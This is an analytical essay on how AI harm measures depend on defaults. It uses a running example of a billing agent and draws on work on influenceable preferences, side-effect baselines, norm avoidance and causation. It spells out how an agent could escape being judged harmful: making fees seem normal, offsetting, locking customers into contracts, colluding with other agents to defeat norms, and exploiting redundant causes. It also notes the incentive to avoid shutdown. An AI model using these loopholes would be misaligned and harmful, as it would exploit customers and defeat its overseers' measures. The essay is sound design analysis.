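In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the closely related problem of what an AI system should aim for if it can change the preferences by which people judge it. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making made up of the possible states of a situation, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

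In their version, the reward function depends on a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state, so the same action can get different scores at different times. If no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives a step with conspiracy theories a score of −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he gives it +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps of conspiracy theories, which is more than it gets by leaving him alone. It therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

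The fee works the same way if the default follows last month's practice and the agent manages most of the accounts. With λ = 1 and each fee worth 0.2, the earlier revenue-maximizing agent scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 per account in the first month. The default then drops to 0.6, the fee stops counting as harm, and the agent scores 0.2 a month, so its total is positive from the third month. If λ is 10, the agent scores −3.8 in the first month, but its total is still positive from the 21st month.

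Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it. Having the AI plan over a shorter period doesn't always help. For example, a recommendation system that considers only the next step may choose clickbait, even though users later lose trust in it.

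A fixed default corresponds to scoring everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and pulls him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because by then Bob may ask to stay as he is. Reviewing the billing default every five years would have a similar weakness, since an agent could spread the fee just before each review.

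Scoring an AI's actions by a person's initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and score it at −10 a step. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

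Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Unwanted influence: the AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Unwanted influence, even within a single step |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Lock-in, and unwanted influence on Derek |
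| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | Unwanted influence on Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Too cautious: in most of the examples, only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with no thought for later steps | Unwanted influence such as clickbait, and a less capable AI |
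| Privileged reward | A single set that someone has picked as correct | Someone must pick it, and the AI may still influence people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as doing nothing | Too cautious: in Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

Several of these have a counterpart among defaults. Real-time reward resembles a default that follows current practice, and privileged reward resembles one set by a rule. The counterpart of ParetoUD would forbid any act that counts as harm under at least one default that could come to apply. It would stop the agent from charging the fee, which does a harm of 0.4 if the default is 1, and little would be lost. But it would also forbid an end to paper bills, even if most customers preferred electronic ones.

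The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also concern one person's preferences, although Carroll and colleagues think the model could extend to the changing values of a society.

### Allowing some change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. One of their proposals is a middle course that limits how far an AI may shift people's preferences compared with a reference policy. The total shift over time must stay within a budget, and a separate cap is meant to limit the speed of change.

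The same limits could apply to the billing default. Suppose the reference policy keeps customers' utility at 1 while the agent lowers it by 0.05 a month. The gap is 0.05 in the first month, 0.10 in the second and 0.40 in the eighth. A budget of 0.5 for the sum of the monthly gaps runs out after four months, because 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50. A cap of 0.05 on each month's change would not stop the decline. Kanwal and Tran's formula instead caps the whole gap at each moment, so a cap of 0.05 stops the agent after the first month.

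These limits depend on the reference policy, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also warn that comparing an AI with no intervention is not enough where people's preferences are already becoming harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. If most customers already pay the fee, a reference policy of no intervention would preserve the fee.

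Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the drawbacks of holding on to old standards. In their simulated population, each person has an AI assistant with its own model of that person's values. At each step, the assistant moves its model part of the way toward the person's current values, while its influence pulls the person back toward the model. Conditions change, gradually or in sudden shocks, and people do best if their values fit them. Tomašev and colleagues find that an influence of constant strength can trap people in outdated values, and they suggest that a more adaptive assistant may be preferable.

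The model assumes that some values fit each environment best, so it illustrates a risk without measuring it. But the assistant updates by the same rule as a default that moves a tenth of the way toward current practice each month. Updating such a default more slowly makes it harder for an agent to shift but also more outdated, and no speed avoids both problems.

Updating the default only for good reasons would help. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Several kinds of change seem to be present even in one set of decisions about who should receive a kidney. A gradual shift may be legitimate if people are still working out what they think. If a designer can't tell which changes are legitimate, a simpler test is whether the AI caused them.

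### A world without the agent

A designer can compare the actual world with one in which the agent never acted. The default can then reflect changes the agent did not cause. If other companies switch to electronic bills on their own, the default no longer includes paper bills. But if the fee is common only because of the agent, the default stays at 1.

This comparison detects influence that a simple count misses. Suppose an agent adds the fee to all 10,000 accounts it manages, and other companies copy it on 54,000 of the remaining 90,000. A simple count that leaves out the agent's own accounts still gives a rate of 60%, which makes the fee normal. But nobody would have charged the fee without the agent, so the default is 1 and each fee is a harm of 0.4. The comparison fails, as the simple count does, if several companies introduced the fee independently.

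Similar comparisons are common in research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while it carries a box across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that grows as the world departs from a baseline. They compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
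- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The starting-state baseline works like a default fixed on the day the agent starts. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt first. Similarly, a billing agent might block a customer's ordinary purchase because the purchase would change the account.

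With the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline creates a different problem when the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and can then put it back to reduce its penalty, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

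A billing agent could use offsetting to take money. Suppose another supplier's mistake is about to lower a customer's utility from 1 to 0.8. The agent gets the mistake corrected, earns its reward, and adds a fee that lowers the customer's utility by 0.2. The customer ends up at 0.8, the same as if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives no penalty. A designer can avoid this by using the world without the agent only to determine what is normal for customers in general. The default is then 1, and the fee counts as a harm of 0.2.

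However, it is hard to find out what would be normal. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which also tests agents for side effects, notes that computing an inaction baseline requires a full simulation, and that in chaotic or random environments the result is a range of possible worlds instead of one. If an AI system has managed most of a market's accounts for five years, nobody can observe what customers there would expect without it.

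The meaning of inaction is also unclear. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can be disastrous if the agent is driving a car on a highway. They also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that was never deployed, because an agent's presence can change what others do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, proposed by Kosoy, in which the agent passes every decision to a human.

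The choice of default could determine whether the fee counts as harm. Suppose the company's staff used to manage the bills without adding the fee. If the agent took over but did nothing, bills would go unpaid and late charges would lower each customer's utility to 0.5.

| World used for comparison | Customer's utility there | Harm of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| The company never deployed the agent, and its staff manage the bills | 1 | 0.4 |
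| The agent is in place but does nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| The agent passes every decision to the staff | 1 | 0.4 |

As a company comes to depend more on its agent, the outcome if the agent did nothing gets worse, so the agent can do more damage and still meet the standard set by that outcome. Having the agent pass decisions to people avoids this problem only while the company still employs people who can make them.

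### A baseline renewed at every step

Turner and others proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. In the vase example, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same moment it receives its reward. After that, the vase is safe by default, so putting it back would bring no benefit. Krakovna and colleagues found in their tests that this baseline, with a suitable measure of deviation, avoided both offsetting and interference with the sushi.

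But the baseline now includes everything the agent did before its latest action. In the last month of the eight-month decline, the customer's utility would stay at 0.65 if the agent did nothing, and the agent's cut lowers it to 0.6. The difference of 0.05 is within the tolerance, as it was in each earlier month.

Removing the tolerance does not solve the problem for lasting charges. If the agent sets up an automatic monthly fee in January, the customer pays it from February on even if the agent does nothing, so only January's loss counts. The same is true of a default that follows the previous month.

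Researchers deal with delayed effects by projecting the consequences of each action. The agent then gets a penalty in January for all the months the fee is expected to last. This works if the agent could have avoided setting up the fee, but not if its task requires an action with a bad delayed effect.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent gets a penalty for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

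*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), an online post by Krakovna, describes a more dangerous case. An agent has to drive along a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent has already been penalized for accelerating, so it gains nothing by stopping and might even be penalized again.

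A free trial that becomes a paid subscription has the same structure. Suppose the agent needs to start the trial to get a document for a customer. When it does, it gets a penalty for the subscription likely to follow. The subscription is then the default, so the agent has no incentive to cancel it. If the baseline were instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, letting the subscription begin would count against the agent.

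For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers run the baseline from the start. To prevent harmful offsetting, they suggested rewarding the agent for every moment its task remains done, such as each moment the vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion and that a large enough reward could lead the agent to ignore side effects. They add that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that prevents harmful offsetting but allows the useful kind, such as closing the door.

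### Ignoring changes the agent made

The remaining option is to let norms change for everyone except an agent that changed them itself. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) develops a test of this kind for rules with exceptions. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for when an agent follows the letter of a norm but evades its purpose, such as by deliberately creating the conditions for an exception. For example, some people reportedly adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside.

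In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm, which then no longer applies. An agent that does what the norm would otherwise forbid doesn't comply with it, but violates it only if no exception applies. Failing to comply with a defeated norm is norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
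- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and it could not have reached that goal without defeating the norm.

Alcaraz's formal wording seems to require both excuses at once, but the explanation and the test cases accept either.

The definition needs a way to tell who defeated the norm. In Alcaraz's test, the agent estimates for each available action how likely the norm is to be defeated later. It is responsible unless it chooses an action with the lowest estimated likelihood. The agent also keeps a record of its responsibility, so that a later failure to comply can count against it.

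One example is an autonomous tram that must obey a speed limit unless it is behind schedule. More passengers mean a higher reward, so the tram waits at a stop until it is late, then speeds to make up the time. It breaks no rule, because the exception applies. But it could have kept the speed limit in force by leaving on time, so it is responsible for being late, and its speeding counts against it under the test.

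Alcaraz then compares a policy that just maximizes reward with three methods that rank several aims in strict order. Under these methods, an agent considers a lower aim only to choose between actions that do equally well on the higher ones.

- Lex first minimizes violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximizes reward.
- Lex-C also tries to reach as many goals as possible, by the most compliant route.
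- Lex-O works like Lex-C but also accepts the excuse that the agent defeated the norm while pursuing another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz tested the methods on six small cases. When a method treated several courses of action as equally good, the results show the worst of them.

| Case | Desired behavior | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road, and there is no other route | Drive on the pavement, which is allowed when the road is blocked | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
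| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | Take the detour | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| An agent may buy extra electricity only if it has used less than the optimal amount | Use the optimal amount and buy none | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The agent uses less in order to share with its neighbors | Share, then buy electricity too | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
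| A tram can wait until it is late and then speed | Leave on time | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A tram waits to serve a very busy stop | Wait, then keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The same approach could apply to a statistical default. Suppose a norm forbids an agent from adding an unrequested fee unless most accounts in the market already carry one. The agent sends other companies a sample contract that includes the fee, and the share of accounts with the fee rises from 40% to 60%. The norm would still apply if the agent had sent nothing, so the agent is responsible for defeating it, and any fee the agent adds later counts against it. Because the agent's aims are strictly ranked, no amount of revenue can make up for this.

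Lex-O earns the extra point because it accepts good reasons for defeating a norm. Alcaraz acknowledges that people may disagree about the neighbors case and says those who do could use Lex-C. With Lex-O, much depends on which goals the designer lists. If one goal is to help small companies with their billing, and the best way to do that happens to spread the fee, the agent may have an excuse for charging it.

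There are only six cases, and in all of them each action has one certain result. In an uncertain market, almost anything a large agent does could slightly change the chance that a fee becomes common. The strict test would make the agent responsible for even the smallest increase. Alcaraz mentions that a designer who accepts some risk can add a margin of tolerance at each step. But with a margin of 0.05, ten actions could together raise the probability of defeat by 0.5 without any one of them exceeding it. The test could then miss gradual change, much as a moving default did.

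The test also relies on someone telling the agent during training when a norm has been defeated and when the agent has failed to comply. This is easier to do for a speed limit than for a custom, because customs rarely end at a definite moment.

### Who changed the norm?

Deciding whether an agent changed a norm requires deciding what caused the change. An agent may therefore be able to avoid a finding that it changed a norm in the same ways it can avoid a finding that it did harm.

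Suppose 45% of accounts carry the fee, and two agents each persuade companies with another 10% of accounts to adopt it. The share rises to 65%, so the fee becomes the most common outcome. Either campaign alone would have raised the share to 55%, still a majority, so neither agent is a but-for cause of the change. Alcaraz's test also clears each agent if the other's campaign is held fixed, because neither could then have kept the norm in force. If the designer ignores only changes that a particular agent caused, the default for both agents falls to 0.6.

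An agent could also leave the decisive step to someone else. Suppose it publishes a routine guide to billing practices, and a trade association illegally pressures its members into adopting the fee the guide describes. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering, the illegal pressure is a cause of the new norm, but publishing the guide isn't, because such guides are normal, so the new norm would count as the association's doing.

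If AI agents often promote new fees, promoting them becomes normal, and under the same ordering it no longer counts as a cause of changes in the norm. To prevent this, the designer would need a default for how agents normally influence norms, and would have to protect that default from the agents too. Protecting it raises the same question of who changed it, which leads to an infinite regress.

A designer can stop this regress by using a causal test with no normality ordering, such as AC2, to decide who changed the norm. Under that test, publishing the guide is a cause if the fee would not have spread without it, even if such guides are routine. The two campaigns remain a problem because each was enough on its own. The test also requires evidence about why other companies adopted the fee, which may be as hard to find as it was for the mailboxes on the July 2026 message board.

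Alcaraz notes that several agents might cooperate to defeat each other's norms, a related gap that the thesis leaves for future work. One company's agent could spread a fee that a second company wants to charge, while the second company's agent does the same for the first. Each agent could then say that someone else had changed the norm it no longer follows. Lex-C and Lex-O would still choose a compliant way to reach the goal if one existed, but there might be none if the revenue target were demanding.

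### Wrongdoing by others and redundant causes

A default that no agent could influence would still not block the other two routes. Companies shared payment details with contractors before the agent arrived and would still do so without it, so sharing them counts as typical under all three approaches. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering therefore still clears the agent if it shares the details and a contractor uses them for fraud.

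If two fees are charged simultaneously and each would have overdrawn the account on its own, they do not satisfy H2, whatever the default is. The agent can benefit from this without having changed any norm.

Comparing the customer's account with what it would have held without the agent can even reduce the harm attributed to the agent. Suppose the agent's fee arrives first and the bank then rejects the rival's. With a fixed default of 1, the agent does a harm of 0.4. But without the agent, the rival's fee would have left the customer at 0.6, so if the default is 0.6, the agent has done no harm.

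In research on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to filter out bad outcomes that would have happened by default, so that an agent has no reason to interfere with everything around it. In a reply to a comment on the 2020 post, Vika explains that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. Filtering out such outcomes makes sense for a robot that happens to be nearby when a vase falls, but it also excuses an agent that overdraws a customer's account just before a rival would have.

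## Could harm be judged without any notion of the normal?

An agent can change some defaults, and the ones it can't change go out of date or leave it other ways to have harm excused. A designer might therefore prefer a definition with no default at all. That would mean removing both the normality ordering, which affects what counts as a cause, and the default utility or default action, which affects what counts as a harm. The philosophical case for removing the ordering is strong, but removing the default utility as well has much greater drawbacks.

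### Causes and "the cause"

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. If someone eats a dish and dies, people name the dish as the cause, but the death also depended on the person's constitution and state of health. Mill thought people pick out one condition to suit the conversation. David Lewis likewise asked what makes something one of the causes of an event, and set aside the "invidious discrimination" by which people choose among them. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall called this the egalitarian sense of "cause". In this sense, the causes of a forest fire include the oxygen and the dry wood.

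On this view, an unrequested fee is a cause of the customer's loss whether one company in a hundred charges it or all of them do. When all of them do, people may stop mentioning the fee as a cause, just as they don't mention oxygen when explaining a fire.

Hall later proposed adding defaults to causal models for a different reason. Some cases seemed impossible to tell apart by their equations alone, so critics of defaults have to deal with those cases too.

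### The case against defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue in *Cause without Default* that causal models don't need defaults. Fischer sets out their argument in detail in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*.

Defaults were meant to solve what Halpern and Hitchcock call the problem of isomorphism. Two situations can have the same equations even though people make different causal judgments about them. In their bodyguard example, the victim survives if there is either no poison or an antidote, just as a forest burns if there is either lightning or a lit match. People call the lightning a cause of the fire but don't call the antidote a cause of the survival. Since the equations are the same, something else must explain the difference, and Halpern and Hitchcock propose the normality ordering.

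Blanchard and Schaffer reply that this follows only if both models are good descriptions of their situations. Any theory that uses causal models needs rules for choosing a good one, with or without defaults. One such rule is that variables shouldn't have values "that we are not willing to take seriously". Suppose some flowers die, and either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them by watering them. If the model has a variable for each person, both omissions are causes. But nobody takes seriously the possibility that the queen will water the flowers, so Blanchard and Schaffer leave her out of the model. Only the gardener's omission is then a cause, and no ranking of worlds is needed to get that result.

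If such repairs always work, defaults are unnecessary. Blanchard and Schaffer also think defaults do damage, because statistical, moral and legal standards can conflict and it is unclear which should prevail. Defaults are therefore close to a "free parameter" with which a theorist can "hand-write the result she wants". A company defending its AI agent could use that freedom too.

In experiments, people rate rule-breakers as more of a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer attribute this to a bias that interferes with people's use of a norm-free concept of causation. Güver and Kneer's results with pointless rules fit this explanation, though the responsibility view offers another. Under either explanation, the experiments are a weak reason to build norms into a test of causation.

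McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, adds that even if people's concept of causation depends on norms, causation itself need not. McDonald suggests that one event causes another relative to a set of background possibilities, and that norms only direct people's attention to some of these. In the story about the receptionist's pens, the assistant's taking a pen is a cause of the shortage relative to a possibility in which the professor takes a pen but the assistant doesn't. People overlook this because the assistant followed the rules.

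A normality requirement also seems to exclude some real causes. *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen 2022) gives the example of a revolver in which a catch holds the hammer back after the shooter cocks it by hand. Pulling the trigger moves the catch, and the gun fires because the catch no longer blocks the hammer. The absence of a block is normal, since this is how the gun should work. If only abnormal absences could be causes, the causal chain from the trigger to the shot would have a gap.

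An AI agent could do damage in a similar way by removing a safeguard. Suppose most accounts have no spending limit, and the agent switches off one customer's limit so that a large fee can go through. Having no limit is normal, but this customer lost money because the limit was gone.

### Why Halpern and Hitchcock want causes to be selective

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that, on their account, actual causation is subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They don't mind, because the equations remain objective and judgments of actual causation have a different purpose.

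Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that the concept of actual causation is useful because it identifies what to correct. A fire investigator who listed every cause equally would give the forest's owner little help with that. They argue that people don't need the concept for prediction or rational deliberation. Someone who knows how fires depend on matches, lightning and oxygen can predict them without deciding which factor was "the cause" of a particular fire. Halpern and Hitchcock also mention a suggestion by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that judgments of actual causation pick out relationships that carry over to other circumstances.

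This explains well why people select causes. But an AI agent deciding whether to add a fee needs to predict how the fee would affect the customer, and by Hitchcock and Knobe's own argument, it can do that from the equations alone. Selecting causes is more useful to a court or regulator deciding afterwards what to correct, which can state its reasons for choosing one cause over another.

Halpern and Hitchcock also offer an ordering for people who dislike subjective norms, which treats a system's state at some starting time as the default and any change from it as atypical. A new fee is then atypical no matter how many companies charge it. But if an automatic fee began in January and the starting time is February, the fee is part of the default and canceling it counts as atypical.

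### What a harm would be without a default

If we remove the default utility as well, we are back to the counterfactual comparative account, for which the natural measure is:

harm = max(0, utility under the best alternative − actual utility)

The fee that lowers a customer's utility from 1 to 0.6 is then a harm of 0.4, however common it is. But if the agent could also give the customer a credit that would raise the utility to 1.2, an honest bill without the credit is a harm of 0.2, and the fee is a harm of 0.6. Similarly, Batman harms Robin by keeping his own golf clubs when he could give them to Robin.

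The number of causes grows too. Every neighbor who could have watered the homeowner's flowers is a cause of the flowers' death, and Vaassen notes that theories based on bare dependence would make Jeff Bezos a cause of Vaassen's plants withering. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to treat a patient, Billy. If any of the doctors could have cured Billy but none treats him, each doctor's inaction is a but-for cause of his continued illness. If his loss from the illness is 0.4, the harms attributed to the 100 doctors add up to 40.

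Unlike an AI agent that only avoided doing damage, one that minimized this kind of harm would not distinguish between taking money from customers and declining to give them any. When the outcome of each option is certain, the least harmful option is the one with the highest utility for the customer, so "harm" adds nothing to the agent's objective beyond "utility". The agent that maximizes revenue minus λ times the measured harm, with λ = 10, would give away a credit that cost the company 0.5, because withholding it would bring a penalty of 10 × 0.2 = 2.

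This problem is harder to solve with a better model than the queen example was. Batman was thinking of giving Robin the clubs, so a modeler can't leave that option out as too far-fetched. Leaving a tip is also a serious possibility in countries where waiters don't expect one. The argument against defaults in causation therefore doesn't extend to the default utility. Beckers and colleagues in effect take an intermediate position by using a default utility without a normality ordering.

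They also mention the causal-intrinsic badness account, which avoids the comparison with a normal level in another way. Under this account, an act harms someone if it causes a state that is bad in itself, such as pain. Lacking golf clubs is not bad in itself, so Batman does no harm. Pain doesn't become less bad when it becomes common, so the account could work well for physical suffering. But having less money isn't bad in itself, so the account wouldn't count an unrequested fee as harm unless the fee led to something like distress or hunger.

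### Adding a variable instead of an ordering

The bodyguard's antidote shows how a variable can take the place of a notion of normality. Let P be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then S = max(1 − P, B). In the story, P is 0, and B and S are 1.

The older definition of actual cause lets us suppose that there was poison, so under that definition the antidote is a cause of the survival unless Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering rules it out.

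We can also block it by adding a variable K, which is 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison. Now K = P × B and S = max(1 − P, K). The victim survives in the same combinations of poison and antidote as in the old model. But the older definition requires that, when we suppose there was poison, the antidote still leads to survival even if we hold the steps in between at their actual values. K was actually 0, because there was nothing to neutralize. With poison in the coffee and K held at 0, the victim dies, so the antidote isn't a cause. Most people would agree, and reaching this verdict doesn't require any judgment about what is normal.

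The same method can change who is to blame for an overdraft. The bank collects the agent's and the rival's fees in one batch. If the model is O = max(A, R), neither fee is an actual cause by itself under Beckers and colleagues' definition. The rival's lawyer could add a variable T for whether the rival's fee overdraws an account that the agent has left alone, so that T = R × (1 − A) and O = max(A, T). Both fees are charged, so T is actually 0. If we hold T at 0 and remove the agent's fee, the account stays in credit, so the agent's fee is now a cause by itself and the rival's isn't. The agent's lawyer could add the mirror-image variable, V = A × (1 − R), and make the rival's fee the only cause. All three models give an overdraft for the same combinations of fees.

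A designer could reasonably answer the lawyers by accepting a variable only if it stands for an event that one could observe and intervene on separately. Neutralization qualifies because it is a chemical reaction that someone could detect or prevent. A bank's rejection of a second fee also qualifies when the bank handles charges one at a time, but in the batch case, T doesn't correspond to anything the bank does. This rule would exclude both lawyers' variables, though it gives some power to whoever decides which events the system records.

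Leaving a variable out of a causal model can matter just as much. *Causal Models and Default* (Nappo, 2016) describes a case in which Billy and another person throw rocks that hit a window at the same time. If the model has no variable for Billy's throw, his throw can't count as a cause of the broken window. A company could use this to hide its reliance on someone else's wrongdoing. If it describes sharing payment details with contractors as a background condition instead of something its AI agent chose, the sharing can't count as a cause of any fraud that follows.

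*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such choices need defending. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to justify the model, and the opposing lawyer must know which objections to it are legitimate. One consideration the paper discusses is whether the model is stable, since a court has reason for caution if adding a plausible detail reverses the model's verdict.

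### Which possibilities are serious?

Fischer's main objection to Blanchard and Schaffer is that normality still affects which possibilities one takes seriously. Someone who oddly believed that watering was the queen's job, and that the gardener was not supposed to do it, would leave the gardener out of the model and make the queen the only cause. The norm would then affect the model itself, not just the judgment based on it.

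Limiting the model to serious possibilities could bring back the statistical default. Suppose every company has charged an unrequested fee for ten years, and the fee leaves a customer at 0.6. A company's lawyer might argue that a bill without the fee is no longer a serious possibility, so the model should include only fees of different sizes. If the only alternative is a larger fee that would leave the customer at 0.4, the actual fee does no harm. If the alternative is a smaller fee that would leave the customer at 0.7, the harm is 0.1. The harm is 0.4 only if the model includes a bill with no fee. A designer could insist on including every act the agent could have performed, but then the model would again include every gift the agent could have given.

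Fischer prefers to keep such judgments out of the choice of variables and put them in an explicit default, so that people can see what they disagree about. In Fischer's example, Frontex, the European border agency, linked rescue missions near Libya to a rise in migrant deaths between 2015 and 2016, and the research group Forensic Oceanography criticized that claim. Fischer reads the criticism as an attack on Frontex's causal model. If people's norms also determined their choice of variables, it would be harder to separate a factual dispute like this from a moral one. Similarly, someone auditing an AI system can question a stated default of 0.6, but may never notice an option that the model leaves out.

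Still, a model with a normality ordering involves discretion over both the model and the ordering, so removing the ordering leaves one fewer thing to manipulate. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* acknowledges that adding normality makes it harder to defend a choice of model, although psychological research offers some guidance on what people regard as normal.

Some philosophers have also tried to limit the discretion over variables, but each attempt so far has left a choice of either variables or defaults. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* aims for verdicts that don't change with the choice of variables, but its models still label some values as defaults. McDonald's *Actual Causation* proposes a rule for choosing models that needs no defaults, but the verdicts remain relative to a set of background possibilities.

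### The car that could have alerted its driver

The choice of options matters especially in the example of Bob's autonomous car. His utility is 0.5 because the car steered into the fence. It would have been 0 after a collision, or 1 if he had escaped unhurt.

| Options in the model | Counterfactual comparative account | Beckers and colleagues' definition, with a default utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|
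| Stay on course or swerve | No harm | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Stay on course, swerve or alert Bob, who steers clear | Harm of 0.5 | Strict harm |

Without a default, adding one option changes the verdict from no harm to a harm of 0.5. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, which uses a default, adding the option only makes the harm strict, and their measure gives 0.5 in both cases. Removing the default can therefore make a verdict more sensitive to which options are listed.

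Part of the disagreement is factual. Bob says he would have used the eight seconds he had to swerve into oncoming traffic and return to his lane after passing the stationary vehicle. Suppose an alert would have given him a probability q of escaping unhurt, and that otherwise he would have hit the vehicle. His expected utility after an alert is then q, so alerting him was the better choice only if q was above 0.5. Tests with drivers could help settle whether it was, but they couldn't settle whether the model should include alerting him as an option if the car was unable to do so.

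In Beckers and colleagues' version, the manufacturer may have programmed the car so that, when there was too little time for a handover, it could only stay on course or swerve. The model with two options would then describe the car accurately. An AI agent could similarly limit its own options, for example by signing a contract that commits the customer to a monthly fee for a year. After that, it has no better alternative each month, so no single charge counts as a harm.

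The remedy is to judge the earlier decision too. Signing the contract leaves the customer 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 worse off over the year, and the manufacturer's decision not to let the car alert drivers can be included as a variable in the model. But someone has to look far enough back to find the decision that removed the better option.

### Which escape routes would close?

The table applies three definitions to the earlier examples. None of the definitions uses a normality ordering or a default utility. Each model includes the option of not performing the act.

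| Act | But-for comparison only | Beckers and colleagues' causal test | Older definition of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent charges a fee that most accounts carry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent shares details with a contractor who commits fraud | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The agent's fee overdraws the account, and the bank then rejects a rival's | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The bank collects the agent's fee and a rival's together | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
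| The insurer collects a premium it is owed in the same batch as the agent's fee | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The agent sends an honest bill but withholds a credit worth 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under all three definitions, the agent can't excuse its fee by making such fees common, or excuse the fraud by leaving it to the contractor, if the model includes the relevant acts and alternatives. Neither result requires removing the default utility, since a fixed default of 1 would give the same figures for the fee and the fraud. It would also avoid treating the withheld credit as a harm.

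Removing normality doesn't by itself close the third route, in which several causes are each enough to produce the harm. The but-for comparison excuses the agent in more cases, even when its fee came first and the bank rejected the rival's. To close this route, a definition must count each redundant cause as a cause. Schaffer has argued that each one is a genuine cause, and the older definition also counts them all.

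Andreas and Guenther (2022) test for causes without supposing that the other cause was absent. They remove information about what happened until the model no longer determines whether the effect occurred. An event can be a cause only if the effect follows once we put that event back. If we forget whether either company charged a fee, we can't tell whether the account is overdrawn. The overdraft follows once we add back the agent's fee, and it also follows if we add back the rival's fee instead.

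The insurer's premium does too, so the innocent insurer again counts as doing the same harm as the agent. To tell them apart, a court would have to ask whether each was entitled to the customer's money, and the answer depends on a rule.
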